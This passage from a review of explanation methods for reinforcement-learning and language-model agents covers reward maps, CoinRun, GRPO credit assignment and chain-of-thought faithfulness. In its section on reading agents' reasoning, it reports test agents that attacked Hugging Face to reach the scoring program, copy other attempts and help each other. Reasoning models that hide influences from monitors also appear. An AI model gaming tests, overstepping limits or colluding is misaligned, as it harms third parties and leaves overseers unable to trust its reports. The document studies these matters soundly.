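| Short way, after trip 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Short way, correct values | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 |

The Q-value is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its reward. The third row shows that the estimate for the short way comes entirely from a safe crossing. Reward decomposition would reveal the missing falls too, but the map also shows that the estimate for the long way assumes the robot will keep left. The 0.5 comes from one trip moving the count halfway from its starting value of zero to 1, so it is not a probability.

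The proof that the map always matches the Q-values is short. Let R be the list of rewards, and let H·R mean multiplying each count by its reward and adding up. At the start, H and Q are both zero, so H·R = Q. If they match before an update, then afterwards

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)\cdot R + \alpha\bigl(1_{s,a}\cdot R + \gamma H(s',a^*)\cdot R\bigr) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

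The right-hand side is the new Q-value, so they still match.

This match alone doesn't show that a map is faithful. If someone moved the 0.225 from "keep left" to "keep right", the total would still be 2.25, because the robot delivers the parcel on either side. We can trust the map because the agent built it from the same experiences as the estimate, one update at a time.

The blackjack example shows how a map can help diagnose a fault. Two agents learned a simplified game in which the player can only take another card or stop. One learned to play well, while the other, trained on a small, fixed set of past experience, tended to stop too early. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the second agent's map for taking a card put more weight on going over 21 than the first agent's did. A simulation could show that the second agent stopped early, but the map shows which mistaken expectation made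 stopping look better. An engineer could then check whether the fixed set contained too many losing hands of that kind.

The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. The proof requires H·R and Q to match at the start of training, but networks with random initial weights don't meet this condition. Setting both outputs to zero at the start wouldn't restore the guarantee, because training a network on one state also changes its outputs for other states, and the two networks would change differently.

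Yau and colleagues argue that a well-trained map should still be a good approximation. Their maps for a simulated taxi look sensible, and for a taxi with a Q-table, comparing the maps of its two best actions revealed two equally good routes. But they warn that a map from a neural network could misrepresent the agent's intention, and they say the method is best suited to small problems.

A belief map for an actor-critic robot's critic would explain less, because it would break down a value estimate that the robot doesn't use to choose its actions.

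### Editing a CoinRun agent

Research on CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how hard it can be to separate an actor from its critic. The player must get past enemies and saw blades to reach a coin at the end of each level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent whose actor and critic shared every layer of a network except the last, which had one output for the value estimate and nine for the actions. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level.

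"Understanding RL Vision" used feature attribution to divide an agent's value estimate among objects that a middle layer had detected. Coins usually raised the estimate, and saw blades usually lowered it. The method also exposed mistakes. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a saw blade.

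Neither mistake affected what the agent did. Hilton and colleagues explain that each mistake lasted only a single frame, which was too brief to have an effect. That is plausible, but the agent also doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions, so the false detections could have changed an action only by also affecting the action outputs.

To test their account of the network, the researchers changed the weights after the middle layer so that later layers would ignore one kind of object. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

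| Version | Failed at a saw blade | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore saw blades | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with saw blades invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both edits mostly had the intended effect, though the rise to 0.97% may have occurred because enemies can turn around. The edited agent still did much better than the original agent did when the saw blades were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting the blades.

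These results are strong evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid saw blades. They don't show that the agent jumps because its value estimate has fallen, since the edit removed the feature from both the actor and the critic. If the researchers had removed the feature only from the value output, the agent would have played exactly as before.

### An actor and a critic with different goals

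The actor and the critic can also learn different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, similarly reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

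Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore seemed to have learned to assign high value to reaching the end wall.

If the actor had the same goal as the critic, it should stop at the wall. The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent ran through and kept going right. The researchers concluded that the actor had learned to move right, that the critic had learned to value the wall, and that neither had properly learned to seek the coin.

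The agent never met a wall like this in training, so the outputs of both the actor and the critic may have been unreliable beyond it. On ordinary levels, moving right, reaching the wall and collecting the coin all go together, and the two may have agreed well enough. But the test shows that a critic can be a poor guide to what an actor will do in a new situation, even though these two shared most of their network. Someone who used the value estimates to explain this agent would have predicted it would stay at the wall.

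Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the actor and the critic might need different information. In their example, an agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones. The best action depends on whether the current part is faulty, but the expected return depends on how many parts are left. Two situations can have the same value and need opposite actions, so an ideal critic could discard information about whether the part is faulty, even though the actor needs it.

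The researchers found a similar difference when they gave actors and critics separate networks in Procgen games. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's contained 20% less. This makes sense because future rewards depend on the rest of the level, while the best next move often doesn't.

The critic still influenced the actor through training. With one of the main algorithms, the separate actor's network contained 37% more information about value than a shared network, although it was never trained to predict value. The researchers attribute this mainly to the critic steering the agent towards situations that contained more information about value. Finding information about value in an actor's network is therefore weak evidence that the actor uses it to choose actions.

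### Asking which outcome the agent acted for

An explanation of an agent's purpose doesn't have to mention value estimates. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by a hypothetical change to the world. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent as the one it took.

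Suppose a well-informed hospital robot takes the long way, which has an expected return of 9, against 6 for the short way. If the short way were also certain to get the parcel there safely, its return would be 10, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the long way. Safe delivery was therefore an intended outcome. If the long way also passes a window, adding a window to the short way would leave its return at 6, so passing the window was only a side effect.

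When nobody knows an agent's beliefs, Ward and colleagues suggest making such changes and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that this test gives the same answer as their definition if the agent acts optimally after every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Most trained agents don't meet this condition. For example, if someone dried the hospital floor but the robot couldn't detect this, it would still take the long way, and the test would wrongly suggest that safety wasn't a reason.

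Ward and colleagues apply the test to the CoinRun agents. The first agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was moved, so they conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. The agent trained with varied coin positions changed its route, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. Their version of the test is weak because it relies on the coin being directly in front of the agent. Touching the coin ends the level, so even an agent that ran into it by accident would stop there. A coin off the agent's usual route would be more informative.

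### Changing the estimate and nothing else

Ward and colleagues' test can show which outcome an agent acts to bring about, but to show that a value estimate caused an action, an experiment has to change the estimate itself and leave everything else the same. What that involves depends on the agent.

| Agent | What to change | What to keep the same | Evidence that the estimate mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
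| Q-learning | The Q-value of one action | The state and the other Q-values | The action changes when the order of the Q-values changes |
| Search | The value estimates of positions that follow one move | The policy output and the amount of search | The agent chooses a different move |
| Actor-critic, in training | The critic's estimates | The starting weights and the random numbers | The trained actors differ consistently over many pairs of runs |
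| Actor-critic, after training | The critic's output | The actor | None is possible, because the actor doesn't use this output |

Liu and colleagues ran the third kind of comparison on their simple choice task, using 4,000 paired runs. A single pair would have been weak evidence, because a small difference early in training can make two agents diverge by chance.

The last row leaves open whether the actor has its own internal estimate. To test this, a researcher could train a probe to predict the return from the actor's memory or middle layers, then add or subtract the probe's pattern while the agent plays, with random patterns for comparison. Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban agent's plans in the same way.

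In CoinRun, the experiment would need another comparison, because the pattern for a low return might largely be the pattern for a saw blade. If adding that pattern made the agent jump, the agent might just be reacting as if a saw blade were there. The researcher would have to lower the internal estimate without adding signs of any particular danger, then check whether the agent switched to an action that led to a higher return.

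## What a language-model agent's written reasoning explains

A researcher who wants to know why a CoinRun agent jumped has to look inside its network. An agent built on a large language model usually writes out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it acts, so looking inside its network can seem unnecessary. If a shopping agent writes "the second pair is over budget, so I'll open the first" and then opens the first, it appears to have explained its choice.

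Developers now train such agents by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, so the three questions about the hospital robot apply to them too. A customer may ask why the agent opened the page for that pair of shoes. A shop owner may ask about the policy, such as why the agent so often picks the first search result. An engineer may ask about credit, such as which training runs led to this habit. The written reasoning can help directly only with the customer's question, because it comes from a single run and the agent has no record of how training changed its weights.

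### Tokens, tool calls and turns

A language model's actions are harder to count than the hospital robot's. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some tokens form a tool call, a command that another program carries out, such as a search or a click. A turn is everything the model writes before the environment responds.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, treat a whole turn as one action, although it may contain thousands of tokens. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that is one of their test environments, an episode can have 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens. It therefore contains 50 actions by their definition, but more than 20,000 if each token counts as an action.

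How we define an action also affects what the written reasoning can explain. If the action is the click, the reasoning came before it and may help explain it. If the action is the whole turn, the reasoning is part of the action and also needs explaining. If the action is a single token, the state includes everything written so far. The word "first" in "I'll open the first" is then almost fully determined by the words before it, and an accurate explanation of it would be of little use to the customer.

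### Four runs, scored together

A common way to train these agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the company DeepSeek introduced it to make training cheaper by doing without a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each run, and the advantage of run i in a group of G runs is

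$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the shopping agent attempts a task four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a run gets that run's number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the two successful runs and pushes down the probability of every token in the two failures. (The full method also limits how far one update can go and penalises the model for moving away from a reference version.)

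If the agent opened the wrong shoes in the last run, went back and bought the right ones, the mistaken click gets +1, the same as the purchase. If the agent searched well in the second run and failed only because it chose the wrong size, the search gets −1. Training can still work, as it can when a return is divided equally among all the steps, but a reader can learn almost nothing about a step from its number in one run.

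GRPO with this kind of score gives the agent's reasoning the same number as its clicks. A sentence in a successful run receives +1 whether or not it correctly describes why the agent acted. The training therefore rewards reasoning that leads to success, but it doesn't directly reward faithful reasoning.

The advantage also depends on how the other runs went. If two of four runs succeed, each success gets +1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four succeed, each gets zero. Feng and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard tasks, and they also test a version without that division.

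GRPO doesn't learn a value estimate, so the engineer has none to explain. The mean of 0.5 serves a similar purpose for the start of the task, but it is only an average of four scores. It doesn't apply to any later point in a run, and the trained agent doesn't use it. The model's network might still contain a prediction of success, which a researcher could test for in the same way as in CoinRun's actor.

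### Credit for single steps

Feng and colleagues wanted credit for single steps without training a critic. Their method, GiGPO, uses the fact that several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. It collects all the actions that the agent took from that state and compares the discounted returns that followed. The step's advantage is then added to the advantage of the whole run:

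$$A(a_t) = A^E(\text{run}) + \omega\,A^S(a_t)$$

Here A^E is the advantage from GRPO, A^S is the step's advantage over the other actions from the same state, and ω is a weight, which the researchers set to 1.

One of their examples is a page of search results where the first item is the right one. In one run, the agent opens the second item, goes back and then opens the first. In another, it clicks to the next page and never finds the right item. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and opening the right item ends the task with a reward of 1.

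| Action from the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 1 | +0.40 |
| Open the second item | 0.81 | +0.21 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is sensible, and GRPO alone would have given the two clicks in the successful run the same credit. But opening the wrong item still gets positive credit, because the agent recovered from it two steps later. The −0.60 for the next page is based on one failed run, and the decisive mistake in that run may have come later.

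The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than 1.1 million products. Each group contained eight runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed, averaged over three rounds of training. PPO is an older method with a critic. The GiGPO figures are for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

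| Method | ALFWorld, small model | ALFWorld, larger model | WebShop, small model | WebShop, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

Step credit clearly helped in both environments. It was also cheap, adding about half a second to a training round of 363 seconds. (That is about 0.15%. The paper gives less than 0.002%, apparently because it treats a fraction as a percentage.)

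GiGPO depends on states recurring. More than 65% of states recurred in ALFWorld, but two web pages that differ only in an advertisement might not count as the same state. If no states recur, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

A method can also match states that it should treat as different. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that two states with the same summary can leave the agent with different problems to solve. For instance, a results page may look the same to an agent with forty steps left and to one with two, but only the first has enough steps to browse. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called HGPO, which therefore also compares what happened before the agent reached the state. That paper's own method, ProGPO, estimates progress from statistics of the group's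 runs, without human labels or a separate value network.

A deeper objection is that GiGPO still scores steps by how their runs ended. *Every Step Counts* (2026) argues that this doesn't evaluate whether an intermediate piece of reasoning was useful, and proposes rewarding the process directly. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) instead merges all the runs into one graph of states and the moves between them, and *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) also uses such a graph to assign credit. A good early step in a failed run could then get credit if it led to a state from which another run succeeded.

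A higher success rate doesn't prove that the credit for any particular step was right, but the engineer could still use a log of step credits to check whether training had repeatedly rewarded the agent for opening the first result. That would help explain the habit the shop owner noticed.

### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Once a model has been trained, a researcher can measure directly how much a step in its reasoning matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this for single sentences:

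1. They take a piece of reasoning that the model has already written and choose a sentence.
2. They cut the text just before that sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
3. They restore the sentence, cut the text just after it, and again let the model continue 100 times.
4. From the continuations in step 2, they keep those where the replacement sentence has a different meaning, as judged by a program that measures similarity.
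5. They compare the two sets of final answers.

With S for the original sentence, T for its replacement, and A and A′ for the final answers with and without S, the score is

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

This is closely related to an advantage. Here the state is the question and the text so far, the action is the next sentence, and the return is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of right answers in step 3 estimates q(s,a), the share in step 2 estimates v(s), and their difference estimates the advantage. Resampling can therefore give each sentence a separate credit, which GRPO does not.

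Unlike an advantage, the importance score has no sign. If a question has two possible answers, a sentence that raises accuracy from 50% to 90% scores 0.51, and so does one that lowers it from 50% to 10%. Their advantages would be +0.4 and −0.4.

The filter in step 4 also changes the comparison. Suppose the model would write a sentence with this meaning 60% of the time, and its accuracy is 90% when it does and 40% when it doesn't. Its average accuracy from that point is 70%, so the sentence has an advantage of 0.2. Compared only with sentences that have a different meaning, it raises accuracy by 0.5. The larger figure is the better answer to "why this sentence rather than another?"

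Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and examined one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, mattered more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

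An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, instead ranks calculations as most important. But a calculation may be bound to appear once the model has chosen a plan. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, giving 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led it to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. The older test did not show this rise because it made the model answer before it had done the conversion.

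Two further measures, based on the model's attention (how strongly its network draws on earlier text), gave these findings some support. In one, the researchers blocked attention to a sentence and recorded how later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The researchers consider this substantial because the methods capture partly different things and resampling is noisy, but it is still weak support for the importance of any single sentence.

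Resampling can also miss an important idea. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that a reasoning model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the answer doesn't change and the original sentence looks unimportant. Hiding only the arrow on the driverless car's sign had the same result. *Thought Branches* therefore measures how many times a researcher must intervene to keep an idea out, and what happens to the answer when the idea is absent from the whole text.

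Resampling also takes a lot of computation. A solution of 144 sentences could need about 14,400 continuations, and Feng and colleagues rejected a similar method of assigning credit to steps during training because it required too much computation. For an agent that uses tools, the researcher would also have to return the environment to the same state each time. That is easy in a simulated shop but impossible if the agent has already emailed a real person.

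### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A sentence in a model's reasoning can strongly affect the answer without revealing why the model wrote it. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours answer A, and the model then writes "option A fits the definition best" and answers A. Resampling might correctly show that the answer depended on this sentence. But if the model wrote it only because of the professor's opinion, a reader of the reasoning would get the wrong explanation for the answer.

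Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were right and others were deliberately wrong. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the questions came from MMLU and GPQA, two standard collections, and there were six kinds of hint, including a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer.

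When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and R1 in 39%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* adds that the rates fell to 20% for Claude and 29% for R1 on potentially harmful prompts, and were lower on harder questions.

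The design is strong because the researchers inserted the hints themselves, as with the hint pixels in Atari games. They could identify a hint's influence from the change in the answer, without relying on the model's account. The results show that a model's failure to mention an influence in its reasoning is poor evidence that the influence had no effect.

The results are less informative about long tasks. The models could answer these questions without writing any reasoning, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the written reasoning may have contributed little to the answers. An agent that has to convert a number or compare twenty products may need to write down its intermediate steps, which would make them harder to leave out. The researchers conclude that reading a model's reasoning is unlikely to catch rare and catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least in settings like theirs, but might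 still help people notice undesired behaviour. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for later ones could be quite different.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use. If a model answers yes when asked whether X is larger than Y, and also yes when asked whether Y is larger than X, at least one of its arguments must be wrong. If it also changes its line of argument to support each yes, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. The paper found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

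*Lie to Me* (2026) describes more recent work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a person can detect what matters by reading the reasoning. Reasoning can be accurate but still hard to monitor if it omits a key factor. Monitorability varies sharply between model families. The review also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes before its answer may be more faithful than the explanation in the answer. The shopping agent's customer would usually see only the explanation in the answer.

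### Reading the reasoning of 1,300 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers seven questions, including what the agents did, whether they worked together, and what their reasoning was. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked out the sequence of events from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that they had exchanged. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents took part in the attack. To study motives, it had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives: 97 wanted access to the test's scoring program or information about it, 89 were looking for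 solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The labels also classify only what the agents wrote, which might omit an influence, just as Claude's reasoning omitted hints. The agents did often write that what they were doing was not an intended part of the task. But METR couldn't run the main model involved, so it couldn't remove a stated motive and see whether the agents still joined. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

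## Which explanations help people understand an agent

An explanation can be faithful without helping the person reading it, so finding out whether explanations help requires studies with people. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers routinely evaluate explanations of agents without consulting anyone. When researchers do consult people, they often measure only how confident those people feel or how well they think they understand.

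The most useful studies are controlled experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to see different explanations of the same agents, then ask everyone the same questions.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn. One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars (the agent's Q-values, split into six kinds of reward), and a fourth saw both.

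At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its actual choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers graded these descriptions, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, and adding or deducting small amounts for details.

The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 studies. Neither explanation had a significant effect by itself, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they report no direct comparison between the group with both and the group with only reward bars. People who saw reward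 bars, with or without saliency maps, did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps in the same comparison was weaker (p = 0.086). I estimate from the published statistics that the bars account for about 5% of the variation in scores and the maps for about 2%.

People also learned different things from the two explanations. Even the agent's estimates for attacking enemies included large penalties for harming friends, although after training it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. The cause was its training algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the return of the policy used during training, including random actions, some of which had hit friends. All eight participants who noticed this fault had seen the reward bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps, but this is weak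 evidence that the maps helped, because about half of all participants had seen them.

No explanation consistently improved predictions. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the group with no explanation already predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. At another, the agent's choice depended on its own health, and everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. At three more, the group with both explanations predicted worst, even though it gave the best descriptions, and the group with neither predicted best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

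### Predicting Ms. Pac-Man's next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps on 40 people, who watched clips that stopped just before Ms. Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same frames. Over ten clips, people with maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and people with screenshots 56.5%, not a significant difference.

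People who saw the maps instead of the screenshots lost clear information about the walls and what each object was. Their equal score suggests the maps made up for this loss. The result doesn't show whether a map helps someone who can also see the screenshot.

Results also differed widely between clips, which the averages don't show. In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Among people with screenshots, 75% predicted that she would go for the cherry, as a human player might, while 60% of people with maps correctly predicted that she would go down. People with maps also did better on one other clip, and people with screenshots did better on a third. Maps may be most useful when an agent pursues something that a person wouldn't.

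People also found the maps hard to read. In a separate task, they judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just watched. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. Longer training might also have made their predictions more accurate.

### Better scenes or more information about each scene

*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) reports three studies that add explanations of single actions to summaries of a policy. The first, which Huber and three colleagues published in 2021, had 133 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants watched clips of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned from the normal score, one from power pills only, and one with an extra penalty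 for being eaten.

Some people saw randomly chosen clips and others saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. In each group, about half saw a saliency map laid over the video in green. Everyone selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play for them. Guessing would give an average of 1.5 correct choices out of 3.

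| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for selecting objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Without maps, better clips significantly improved both results. Adding maps did not significantly improve either result, and may have done harm when the clips were random. Huber tested only whether the maps raised the score for selecting objects and got p = 0.965. A test for a change in either direction would have given a p of about 0.07, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.73 deserves some attention.

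Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. A moving heat map on a video is hard to follow, and people can misread it. In pilot studies, an agent that had not yet learned what mattered had a map that lit up many areas. Some people thought this agent was good because they took the map to mean that it was considering more information. The maps showed more promise when people described the agents' strategies in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, those descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088).

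Septon and colleagues used a similar design but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They ran one study on a driving game with 127 people and another on Ms. Pac-Man with 159. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, for example whether it gave more weight to speed or to keeping to the right-hand lane.

In both games, both groups with reward bars did significantly better than both groups without them. HIGHLIGHTS improved on random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man. With reward bars, the choice of scenes made no significant difference overall, though HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with reward bars were right 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS scenes and 44% with random ones, but the margins of error overlap widely.

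Two features of the design favoured the bars. People with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, so the groups differed in more than the bars. Septon and colleagues also based the answer key for the Ms. Pac-Man agents' preferences partly on the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers the bars display. Someone who read the bars accurately would therefore tend to match the answer key even where the Q-values poorly predicted the agent's behaviour.

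Huber's third study tested counterfactual explanations, again with three Ms. Pac-Man agents. Participants saw five important scenes per agent and selected the objects that mattered most to it, earning up to one point per agent. Those who saw only the scenes scored 0.80 out of 3. Those who also saw counterfactuals from an older method scored 1.18, and those who saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL scored 1.65, significantly higher than both other groups.

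Exclusions reduced the GANterfactual-RL group from 30 people to 23, while the group without counterfactuals kept all 30. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could only apply to people who were shown them. This probably favoured GANterfactual-RL, but it can't explain the whole result. Even if all seven excluded people had scored zero, the group's average would have been about 1.27.

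### A causal diagram for expert players

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, explain an agent with a diagram of causes and effects. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build barracks and produce fighting units. Experts first choose the quantities that the diagram will show, such as the number of heavy units on each side. The researchers then record many games and proceed as follows:

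1. For each pair of quantities, they fit a statistical model f that predicts the next change in quantity i from quantity j and the other quantities, x.
2. They use the model to estimate how that change would differ if quantity j were one standard deviation above its average instead of at its average:

$$\tau_{ji} = f(j = 1,\, x) - f(j = 0,\, x)$$

3. They draw an arrow from j to i if at least the middle 95% of the model's estimates lie on the same side of zero.

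A global diagram summarises all the recorded games. A local diagram applies the same models to a single moment and labels each arrow with its strength. In one example, the arrows suggest that the agent should build a barracks and produce ranged units to reduce the enemy's heavy units, which is what happened next.

The estimates are causal only if the chosen quantities include everything relevant. Some arrows may describe the rules of the game rather than the agent, since barracks produce light units whoever is playing. Zhang and colleagues say the diagrams describe the policy's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. In their example, two arrows show a trade-off between the agent's heavy and ranged units, but these arrows disappeared from the global diagram when the researchers raised the threshold from 95% to 99%.

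Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the diagrams. In one task, they saw a game state and chose from several answers about what would happen next. Each player answered different questions with and without a local diagram. They could look back at earlier states only when they had no diagram. According to the main text, they also had SHAP scores in that condition, but the appendix mentions only the game states. All 8 answers given with a diagram were correct, compared with 4 of 8 without one.

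This result is promising, but the evidence is weak. If each player answered once under each condition, four players did better with the diagram and none did worse, and a split that one-sided would arise by chance one time in eight. One sample question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and arrows in the diagram show almost exactly that. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons.

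### Teaching a policy by examples

People can also learn a policy through lessons. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots choose their routes. One was a taxi that avoided mud if the detour was short enough, and the other could pick up a skateboard to make travel easier. Everyone watched demonstrations, took short tests and received corrections. In the tests, one group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and the third had to find the mistake in a wrong route first.

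Narayan measured whether people predicted the best route and how much reward their predicted route would lose compared with the best one, which is called regret. If someone predicted that a well-informed hospital robot would take the short way, the regret would be 9 − 6 = 3. Unlike a count of correct answers, regret gives partial credit for near misses.

Participants took one test straight after the lessons, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Narayan writes in the thesis's abstract that explaining and correcting mistakes improved people's memory of the policy, but the differences in how scores changed between the two tests were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret).

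Of the 25 people who explained their answers, 15 mainly discussed the robot's rewards and penalties for features such as mud, which they had to infer from examples of the policy. They generally made better predictions than people who copied earlier demonstrations. This is only a correlation, and people who are good at such tasks may tend to reason that way.

### Why the results differ

These studies' findings on saliency maps, summaries and reward bars conflict largely because their tasks differed. An explanation tends to do well when it comes close to stating the answer to the task it is tested on.

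| Study | Task | What did best | How it helps with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Describe how the agent decides | Reward bars with saliency maps | The bars show that the agent adds up expected rewards |
| Iyer and colleagues | Predict the next move | Neither maps nor screenshots | Each leaves out information that the other shows |
| Huber, first study | Choose the better player | HIGHLIGHTS clips | The clips show how each agent plays when it matters |
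| Septon and colleagues | Rank the agent's priorities | Reward bars | The bars show the expected reward of each kind |
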